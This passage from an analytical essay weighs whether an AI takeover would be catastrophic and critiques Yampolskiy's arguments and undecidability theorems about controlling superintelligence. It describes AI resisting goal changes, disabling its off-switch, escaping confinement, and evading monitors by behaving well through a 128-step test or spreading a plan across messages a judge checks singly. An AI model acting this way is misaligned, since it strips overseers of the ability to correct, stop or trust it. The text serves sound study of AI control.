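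People who keep control can still decide to share it later, whereas a takeover commits them to whatever goals the AIs have. This is a strong reason not to risk a takeover, but a weaker reason to be 95 per cent confident that the result would be terrible, because a future that nobody chose could still turn out well.

### Living at another's mercy

A separate objection to AI rule applies however the AIs behave. In Pettit's political philosophy, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces those who hold it to respect the interests of the people it affects.

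Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that even a pet with a kind owner can roam the house only for as long as the owner allows it.

Sparrow thinks people would not be free under a friendly AI, even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it. His reason is that free citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, whereas people could not overthrow a superintelligence. They would be free only if it were *unable* to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one with that limit.

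He also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People ruled by a superintelligence would have a reason to flatter it and would struggle to make plans, since it could always change its mind. People in the lockout would be in this position even if the AIs never cut off another city's electricity.

Sparrow's argument applies to any superintelligence that people couldn't overrule, including a friendly one that never seized power. He accepts this and concludes that people have strong reason to stop research that might create one. So the argument can't show what is especially bad about a hostile takeover. It also doesn't show that domination would destroy most of the future's value, unless freedom makes up most of that value. Bales adds that AIs might build institutions that limited their own power over people, though he considers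 this unlikely if the AIs don't care about human flourishing.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life and nobody could overthrow him. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still stop them from doing terrible things. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that dominated people could prevent it. Luck prefers the future with the dominating AI, even though people in it are less free. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children because children need care.

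Luck shows that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms if the ruler is good enough, but he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be. People would have more reason to doubt it after a hostile takeover, because the AIs would have begun by overriding their wishes. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and leave their parents' control, which people could not do under a permanent takeover.

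### A comfortable humanity

A century into the lockout, the AIs could have cured most diseases and ended poverty, and people could be happier than they are today. An extract from Ord's book in Nautilus mentions a darker version, the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. Ord describes outcomes like this as close to the best cases for flawed attempts at alignment, because the developers were at least trying to give the AI human values.

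Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers lost potential, so the comfortable lockout could be one even if it didn't make people's lives much worse. He estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives, or about 10¹⁸ years of life if each lasts a century. The reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life. If people kept the Earth and the AIs used everything else for something worthless, humanity would get only about one part in 10¹⁶ of what it could have had.

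This calculation depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumptions that the value of lives can be added up and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. Many philosophers disagree. On some "person-affecting" views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone who holds such a view might see the comfortable lockout as an insult to human freedom, or even as an improvement, but not as a loss on a cosmic scale.

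### Could human rule be worse?

AI rule might be better than some of the alternatives. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing power is different from a democracy losing it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* describes disempowerment as a catastrophe when it makes the future substantially worse than it would have been under continued human control. But human control could also be terrible. Greaves's examples of possible existential catastrophes include a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live very badly.

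Obedient AI could help create such a regime, which is one half of the dilemma Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They point out that people seizing power this way would need the AI to be aligned with them, because they couldn't rely on a disobedient system to carry out a long plan. An AI that follows orders more reliably is less likely to take over but more useful to a would-be tyrant.

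Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma, because much depends on whose goals the AI serves. Everyone outside the group it serves is at risk if that group is small, but nobody is left out if it serves every being whose interests matter. Partial alignment might also prevent a takeover without making misuse likely, though it could equally make misuse easier while doing little to prevent a takeover.

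Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that several current methods probably increase the risk of misuse. One is to train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful to users, including dangerous ones. Its designers could use the same method to give it harmful goals. Safety researchers also want AIs to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them, but whoever can correct an AI can also redirect it. An AI that refused to help a dictator would be harder to misuse, but it would have to disobey some of the people in charge of it, and they would have to trust its judgement about when to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that their conclusions are speculative and cover only a few techniques.

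Some policies could reduce both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. Letting anyone download powerful models is harder to judge, because it lets more people misuse them but also stops a few organisations from controlling them all. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would provide, whether or not it escaped control. If so, preventing an AI takeover would leave much of the danger in place.

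### Disagreements about facts and about values

People who disagree about whether a survivable takeover would be a catastrophe may expect different outcomes, value different things, or both.

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Could people ever regain power? | Factual |
| What would the AIs do with the future? | Factual |
| Would the AIs be conscious? | Mainly factual, though nobody has an agreed test |
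| Is a tyrant with obedient AI more likely than an AI takeover? | Factual |
| Could happy AIs make up for humanity's loss of power? | About values |
| Is it a loss if future people never exist? | About values |
| Is it wrong to live at the mercy of a kind ruler? | About values |

Better evidence about AI training could change someone's mind about what goals AIs would have, but it could not settle whether a comfortable life without political power is good enough. Sparrow and Luck, for example, could agree on every fact about a friendly superintelligence and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

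Some philosophers give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and so may not regard human extinction as a great loss. For them, a takeover that kept people alive in misery could be worse than one that killed everyone. Greaves expects that people who doubt that extinction is very bad would probably still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

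## What does Yampolskiy's case that AI cannot be controlled establish?

The most sweeping argument that people could never regain power after an AI takeover starts from the claim that they could never fully control a superintelligence in the first place. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for this claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and in a journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

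Yampolskiy complains that AI safety researchers assume the control problem can be solved, though nobody has proved that it can. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that people call something "impossible" either because it has been mathematically proved impossible from stated axioms or because they can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy borrows this distinction and wants to show that control is impossible in the first, stricter sense.

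Yampolskiy collects more than 30 definitions of the control problem, then offers his own, which asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also work on weaker systems. That is true, but failure in the worst case doesn't imply failure in easier ones. He accepts that people can fully check and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves systems between that program and a superintelligence to future work. Since a takeover doesn't require a superintelligence, his argument doesn't cover every takeover.

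His standard of success is also demanding. He sets out to show that people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty".

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy illustrates four types of control with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit control*, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit control*, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under *aligned control*, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated control*, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

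The forms of control Yampolskiy considers range from a person making the decisions to a machine making them, and he sees problems with both extremes. People give careless, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders, so an AI that obeys them can do harm, but an AI that overrides them for their own good has taken control away from them. He also considers merging people with machines, but he expects the human brain to become a bottleneck in any such combination and eventually be left out.

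All four describe how an AI chooses what to do, but not whether anyone can stop it afterwards. A car might decide to drive to the gym but halt whenever the passenger pulled an emergency brake. It would be making its own decisions, but the passenger could still overrule it. The *International AI Safety Report* counts this ability to adjust or halt a system as part of control.

### The order "Disobey!"

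Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" Obeying that order requires disobeying it, so the AI breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys. He distinguishes this from an order such as "draw a four-sided triangle", which nobody can carry out but doesn't turn obedience into disobedience.

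The paradox of the order "Disobey!" shows that no AI or person could obey every order that someone might put into words. A private can't obey a sergeant who shouts "Disobey!", yet nobody concludes from this that armies are uncontrollable. The paradox also doesn't depend on intelligence. Yampolskiy gives Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as an example of explicit control, and Siri could no more obey the order than a superintelligence could.

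The paradox also doesn't show any danger. An AI could respond to a meaningless order by saying so and waiting for another. A takeover depends more on whether the AI would obey a clear order, such as "shut down", and the paradox gives no reason to think it wouldn't. The example of the car that stops on the motorway is a better objection to explicit control, because it shows how literal obedience can kill someone. But that is an ordinary engineering problem, which designers can gradually reduce.

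### Acting on people's idealised wishes

For delegated control, Yampolskiy takes as his example an old proposal of Yudkowsky's, known as coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the idealised version H10000000, and argues roughly as follows:

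1. The AI would carry out the wishes of H10000000.
2. Those wishes would differ from the wishes of H0, and H0 would not accept a sudden switch.
3. The AI would therefore have to force the new values on people, rewire them, or replace them with others who held those values.
4. So people alive today would be neither in control nor safe.

He adds that the idealised humanity might come to believe that creating new people is wrong, and so die out. He also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who imagined a superintelligence that decides, out of kindness, that it would be best if no conscious beings existed.

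The third step doesn't follow from the second. Better-informed people might well want everyone to change at their own pace, and an AI acting on that wish would not force a sudden switch on anyone. Yampolskiy assumes that an adviser would be useless unless its values differed from ours, but an adviser can also be useful because it knows more. A doctor may want exactly what the patient wants, the patient's recovery, and still be worth consulting.

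Yampolskiy's conclusion about control is better supported than his conclusion about safety. People under delegated control are more or less by definition not in charge, and Sparrow objects to this even when the AI is friendly. Whether they are safe depends on the AI's goals. Yampolskiy compares them to babies, who have no control over their parents but are much safer with them than without them. Since babies and their parents also have different values, the comparison counts against his claim that any difference in values between people and a superintelligence would make people unsafe.

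### The cases in between

Yampolskiy deals with implicit and aligned control in a few sentences. He calls them "just intermediates" between the two extremes and says that each one trades some safety for some control "without guaranteeing either". He writes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both".

This is the weakest part of the proof, because designers would presumably aim for something in between, and failure at both extremes doesn't mean that every design between them fails. The car that pulls over at the first safe place, for example, gives the passenger nearly everything they asked for at little risk. To rule out the intermediate designs, Yampolskiy would have to show that each one fails badly, but he shows only that none is guaranteed to work.

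Readers raised the same objection when *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by von Wendt and Ellen, summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong. One accepted that controlling superintelligence is a severe problem, but thought the arguments relied on unusual meanings of words and that nothing supported the claim that no intermediate design could work. Linda Linsefors, in private comments, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. That survey draws on theorems from computing and control theory, and is a separate argument that could succeed even if the four-part proof fails.

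Yampolskiy also concedes that developers could find an equilibrium in which they gave up some capability for some control, and that the result could still be very useful while posing only "a limited degree of risk". In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the paper for general readers, he calls this equilibrium "our best chance to protect our species". He also suggests building a collection of powerful but narrow AIs, each easier to control than one general system.

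### One unsafe copy

Even a perfectly safe AI would not make the world safe if somebody else ran a dangerous one. Dustin Juliano calls the task of keeping *every* advanced AI under human control the global control problem, and Yampolskiy quotes two short proofs by Juliano that it has no solution.

The first proof starts with a program that its makers have proved safe. Someone runs it inside a simulated computer, extracts the instructions, removes the safety features and distributes the altered copy so widely that nobody can recall it. In the second proof, a different group independently develops an equally capable AI with no safety features and releases it. In both cases, an unsafe alternative becomes easily available, so people no longer control every AI.

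Both proofs are right that safe designs are not enough if people can remove the safety features or ignore them. But they assume that somebody gets hold of the program, has enough computing power to run it, and releases it before anyone can intervene, all of which are hard. The proofs show that such a release would defeat global control, but not that one is inevitable or what would happen next. The unsafe copy might face equally capable safe AIs that have far more computers and the support of most governments. People might still be able to stop the copies from ruling the world, even though nobody could recall every one.

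### Certainty and likelihood

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody will ever find a design for a controlled superintelligence, because "no such design is possible". His proof supports a much weaker claim, that nobody can be certain of having both safety and control. The proof doesn't help us estimate the chance of disaster, because the weaker claim would be true whether that chance were one in a million or 99.9 per cent, the figure in the title of VladTV's June 2026 interview with him, *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*.

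One of his other arguments that failure is likely uses attendance at AI conferences. A leading conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, which suggests that 1 per cent of researchers care about safety. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, he calculates, they would have at most a 9 per cent chance of building the first human-level AI, leaving at least a 91 per cent chance that it comes from people who weren't designing for safety. But the two groups aren't in a race, because the people who build a system and the people who make it safe can work on the same model at the same company. And if the problem is a shortage of safety researchers, hiring more would help, whereas it wouldn't if control were impossible.

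Yampolskiy also argues that a controller must be at least as intelligent as whatever it controls, so people would need a second, controlled superintelligence to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on without end. He similarly argues that only someone as intelligent as a superintelligence could predict its decisions. But people can predict that a chess program will beat them without predicting its moves, and they can switch it off even though they can't beat it. A superintelligence, however, might foresee being switched off and disable the switch. The regress is therefore a serious problem mainly if the AI is working against its supervisors.

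Yampolskiy replies to the objection that he demands too much by saying that where human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that a failure rate people accept in cars could be intolerable in a machine that might kill everyone. But reducing the chance of catastrophe from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would still be a great improvement. Yampolskiy accepts this in his recommendations, where he writes that researchers may never make AI completely safe but "can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts".

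Later papers have tended to treat control as a matter of degree or to limit what they claim is impossible. Sawsan Haider, in a paper on containing AI, argues only that *complete* control, defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose varying amounts of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective controllability, treats people's ability to interrupt or override AI as something engineers can strengthen, though stronger controls might make systems less useful and introduce new faults, and somebody has to decide who may use the controls. On this view, control is a last line of defence for when alignment falls short. It can be worth having even if it sometimes fails.

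### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy's other main reply is that the burden of proof falls on those who think control is possible. Ideally they would produce a working design. He challenges them to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible, which he calls the only way to disprove his findings definitively.

Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, has a chapter on uncontrollability. According to the publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he thinks nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled. This is a reasonable rule for companies, because anyone who wants to build a machine that might end civilisation should have to show that it won't. Yampolskiy also wants developers to make AI limitable, transparent and easy to understand, and to include ways of undoing changes. He would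 consider moratoriums and partial bans.

The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't show that control is impossible. If nobody has proved it either way, the question is open. Yampolskiy's claim covers every possible design, and he quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a single counterexample would refute a claim of that kind. He also quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton's complaint that people who offer impossibility proofs often rule out one class of methods and merely assume that there are no others. The case for not building superintelligence yet needs only the weaker premise that nobody currently knows how to control one.

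### The researchers he quotes against himself

Yampolskiy fairly observes that researchers who think control is possible have mostly given opinions rather than proofs. He quotes Yudkowsky, for example, who thought programmers should be able, "in principle and in difficult practice", to choose an AI's preferences and keep them stable while it improved itself. Yudkowsky also said he would have felt "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if people had 200 years and no penalty for failure.

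Yudkowsky sounds much less relaxed now. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods. But it doesn't say that better methods are impossible, and it says governments could avert the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response. Yudkowsky's forecast is now similarly bleak to Yampolskiy's, but for different reasons.

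Paul Christiano thinks that clean problems about algorithms are usually either solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, so early failures to solve alignment are not strong evidence that it can't be done. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful because it would give everyone a reason to agree not to build dangerous systems.

The AI theorists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter accept that controlling a far more intelligent system "may be nearly impossible" if it is trying to escape. But they see one great advantage for people, which is that designers decide the system's goals. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom Yampolskiy also quotes, says "we would be toast" if the task were to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it.

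These are reasons to hope that people can prevent a takeover, but they give little reason to expect that people could recover from one. Once an AI has turned hostile, its designers have already lost the advantage that Everitt and Hutter describe, and people face something much closer to the hopeless task that Russell describes. So the optimists' remarks, though informal judgements, give more reason to worry about recovery than Yampolskiy's proof does.

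### From imperfect control to irreversible loss

Yampolskiy's proof is about designing a system that stays safe and under control, not about what people could do after an AI had seized power. One of the definitions he collected, from Andrew Critch and David Krueger, covers people's ability to "retain or regain control" of a situation involving AI, but his own definition covers only remaining in control.

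Yampolskiy also uses "uncontrollable" for systems that are not hostile. "Superintelligence is not rebelling", he writes, "it is uncontrollable to begin with". He says losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the AI decides everything. The car that goes to the gym and the AIs in the winter lockout are both uncontrolled in this sense, but only the AIs in the lockout defeat people who are trying to stop them.

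Yampolskiy thinks there should be an "undo" button in case putting AI in charge turns out badly, and regrets that not every approach now under consideration has one. If his proof showed that every loss of control was permanent, no approach could have an undo button.

Yampolskiy's later arguments rely more on the need for control to be permanent. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several AI language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, in a system that rewrites itself, and that existential risks allow no second chance.

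The comparison with perpetual motion assumes too much, since physicists rule that out by a well-tested law of nature and nobody has found a similar law about AI. The premise about second chances matters more. Suppose control fails with probability *p* each year, and that a fraction *r* of failures are irreversible. If the years are independent and people fully restore control after every other failure, then over *n* years:

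chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

chance of an irreversible failure = 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

At an invented failure rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure over a century is 63 per cent. The chance of permanent loss of control is also 63 per cent if every failure is irreversible, but about 1 per cent if only one failure in a hundred is.

Yampolskiy's points about bugs and security flaws give good reason to think that *p*, the chance of a failure in a given period, is above zero. Over a long enough time, even a small *p* makes some failure almost certain. But these points are not evidence about *r*, the chance that people can't recover from a failure. When he says that there is no second chance, he is in effect assuming that *r* is 1. People could stop and investigate the Claude models' break-ins during tests in 2026, so *r* is below 1 for present systems, but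 a superintelligence might be very different.

Yampolskiy also disagrees on this point with Yann LeCun, who expects AI to develop gradually and people to find countermeasures as new dangers appear. Koçak and colleagues compared their arguments and found that both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. The two men disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

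To get from "nobody can guarantee control" to "nobody could regain it", an argument needs several further premises:

1. **The AI resists correction.** Barten and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, argue that an AI should be expected to resist any change to its goal, since the change would stop it achieving the goal it has now.
2. **It can gain power in the physical world.** They suggest the familiar routes of persuasion, money and hacking. In their most alarming example, an AI that has to develop a universal vaccine reasons that a virus would mutate less if there were fewer people, and designs the vaccine to cause infertility.
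3. **It can defeat every attempt to stop it.** *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defends this premise on the grounds that a superintelligence would anticipate a shutdown and prepare countermeasures beforehand.
4. **It doesn't need people.** The same paper considers it likely that a superintelligence would find ways to get resources without human help. If it couldn't, people might be able to bargain with it or starve it.
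5. **Its advantage lasts.** Amadori and colleagues cite Bostrom's claim that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

None of these follows from the order "Disobey!" or from the lack of a perfect design. The last three mostly rest on the idea that a superintelligence would be clever enough to do whatever it needed to. That is plausible if the superintelligence is extreme enough, but the argument then depends on how extreme it is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) objects that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a quick escape from human limits. The AI would have to find a flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before people responded. Whether it could do each of these depends on how people had built it.

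One argument that doesn't assume hostile AIs comes from *The Control Problem*, a LessWrong essay on whether the problem is unsolved or unsolvable. In the comments, a defender of the essay's argument claims that machines' physical needs are a better guide to their long-run behaviour than their short-term purposes. If so, even AIs that began with harmless goals might eventually make the Earth unfit for people. A reader asked why this was logically necessary, since machines would have the rest of the solar system to use. The defender replied that the argument was about unplanned physical effects, not what machines would decide to do. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that people, or the AIs themselves, could never notice and correct those effects.

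## Do mathematical theorems rule out control of a superintelligence?

Besides his paradox about the order "Disobey!", Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence would require solving sub-problems that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. The best-known theorems behind this argument are sound. But each rules out a particular task, such as judging every possible program without error, and the argument works only if people would need to do that task to stay in control.

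### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof with a librarian whose catalogue lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up their own book and does the opposite of the entry, so the catalogue is wrong about that book whatever the entry is. If a perfect checker for halting existed, a programmer could make it wrong in the same way, by writing a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops for ever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "loops".

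Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. But a program that is still running after a year might stop in the next second, so waiting cannot prove that it will run forever.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no general method can tell whether a program will ever print the letter X. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

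### A perfect harm detector

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a detector that can predict whether running any given program on any given input would harm humans. The detector can't run the program in the real world and watch, because that might cause the harm.

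Suppose such a detector exists, and take any program T whose halting is in doubt. Write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T, sealed off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms humans.

The second instruction runs only if the first one finishes, so the new program harms people if and only if T halts. A perfect harm detector could therefore determine whether any given T halts by checking the new program for harm. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every T, so no perfect harm detector exists.

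To extend this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and has at least one way of harming people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The Max Planck Society's press release gave the result a stronger headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. But Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate until it is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". A detector that made one mistake in a trillion wouldn't meet the theorem's standard but would still be extremely useful. They also note that people run billions of programs every day with no proof that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but say that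 computability theory can't answer that question.

The theorem is also about prediction. An operator who can't tell whether a program would ever stop can still switch it off when it has run for too long. The proof doesn't address the practical question of whether a hostile AI would allow that.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem here because the theorem covers only a program's outputs, whereas containment may also depend on how the program works. For example, a program could write a missile launch code in its memory and erase it before finishing, so anyone watching the memory could read a secret that never appeared in the output. Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover this case, but the two-instruction proof doesn't use it. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing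 a confined AI, persuaded human gatekeepers to release him in three of five experiments. Those experiments are a reason to worry about human guards, but they aren't evidence about what an algorithm can decide.

### One program or all programs?

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, objects that nobody needs to judge every possible program. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is entirely predictable. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers also prove things about particular programs, including whole operating systems.

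One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own comparisons supports this reply. They liken containment to recognising "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. No algorithm can recognise all of them, and the paper mentions about 40 machines with only five internal states whose behaviour nobody had worked out. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains undecidable. Larger cases may stay out of reach, since one six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting.

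CSER also rejects the added assumption. Designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary ones. Such a design is possible in principle, but it would be less useful, because much of the value of present AI agents comes from their writing and running their own code. CSER adds that a system can be predictable in theory and still too complicated to predict in practice. That difficulty is real, but it comes from the size of the system, not from Turing's theorem.

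### A checker that refuses when in doubt

A checker can avoid approving unsafe programs, even unfamiliar ones, if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must make sure that none of them ever performs a forbidden act. No set of checkable rules can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. But the gatekeeper can refuse everything it can't prove safe, and then no unsafe program gets through. An operating-system tool called eBPF already works this way, admitting small extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

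So all the errors in Alfonseca and colleagues' "positive error rate" could be refusals of harmless programs, with no dangerous ones missed.

Rejecting some safe programs loses nothing useful. For any reliable rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook can't approve. The program searches for proof that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A reliable rulebook never approves it, so the program is harmless, but it is also useless. Rejecting other safe programs would lose more. In an exhaustive check of very small systems, a crude rule that banned any system containing the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Better rules would accept more, but they might still have to reject much of a superintelligence's useful work.

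Testing gives much weaker protection than proof. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6 per cent of those whose behaviour could be determined were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test covering only the first 8 steps passed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. That is reassuring about random programs, but a hostile AI could write a program that behaved well for 128 steps and acted unsafely on the next. A gatekeeper that required a valid proof of safety would reject such a program, unless the gatekeeper's own software had a flaw.

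Real computers have limited memory and time, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. Anyone can find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Checking every state a machine could be in is infeasible for anything large, because even 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

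### Building systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues argue that, since undecidability means nobody can verify an arbitrary AI after it is built, developers should assemble AI from parts with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They would also design the AI to always stop within a fixed number of steps. A second program, the judge, could then inspect each output and replace any it rejected with a harmless default. Every released output would meet the judge's standard, without anyone having to predict what the AI would produce.

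The guarantee covers single outputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, warns that the guarantee can fail once developers run a model in a loop, as they do to make an AI agent. A judge that approves each message separately may miss a plan spread over many messages. Melo and colleagues also admit that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

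Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a system able to rewrite itself could change so much that its safety certificate no longer applies. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process and proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for narrow systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

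This proof, too, concerns every possible system. A designer could apply the gatekeeper's policy again and block every self-modification that didn't come with its own proof of safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise finds that no fixed set of rules can certify every safe behaviour above a certain complexity, and recommends attaching a proof to each case. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices, since each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, but the measures remain possible. The danger is that developers in a race would refuse to make those sacrifices.

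### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Another argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its pioneers, used *variety* to mean the number of distinct states that something can be in. Researchers usually measure it in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of that number. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances that hit a system, V_R the variety of the regulator's responses and V_O the variety of the outcomes, the law of requisite variety is

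V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Suppose an AI can cause 16 different disturbances and its operators have 4 possible responses. The operators must then use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, at least 4 different outcomes remain possible. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of 4 and the responses a variety of 2, so at least 2 bits of variety remain uncontrolled. Operators with a single response would face 16 possible outcomes, and they would need 16 responses to guarantee one outcome.

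The law seems to imply that people would lose control of a superintelligence because it could do far more things than they could respond to. Chin and colleagues use the law in their account of losing control to AI. They give the example of a heater that can't keep a room warm during a blizzard because it is too weak or reacts too slowly. They also distinguish between what a controller *can* do and what it *will* do. A government that could shut down every data centre but would never dare to has less variety in practice than in theory.

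The law assumes that different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the "law" is a mathematical theorem, not a law of physics, so it holds only where its assumptions do. Those assumptions often fail. For example, if an AI could be doing any of 16 things on one computer, cutting the power would stop it whichever one it was doing. The same response leads to the same outcome in all 16 cases, so the formula doesn't apply.

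Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, state the law in a way that allows for this. A controller needs at least as much complexity as the set of behaviours that require *distinct* responses, and the number of such behaviours depends on the level of detail. Steering every decision of a superintelligence would need an enormous number of responses, while only stopping it might need very few. They add that enough complexity is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it.

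Cutting the power works only while the AI can't prevent it. If the AI might have its own generator or copies in other countries, cutting the power may not stop it, and operators need a different response for each possibility. So the law gives a reason to worry about an AI that has already spread. But it also applies to AIs trying to rule people. Billions of people can resist in many ways, and an AI regime that wanted to prevent every revolt would need enough responses to deal with them all.

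### Does a controller need a model of what it controls?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) quotes their summary, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem might seem to show that people could never regulate a mind far beyond their own, since they could hardly have an accurate model of it.

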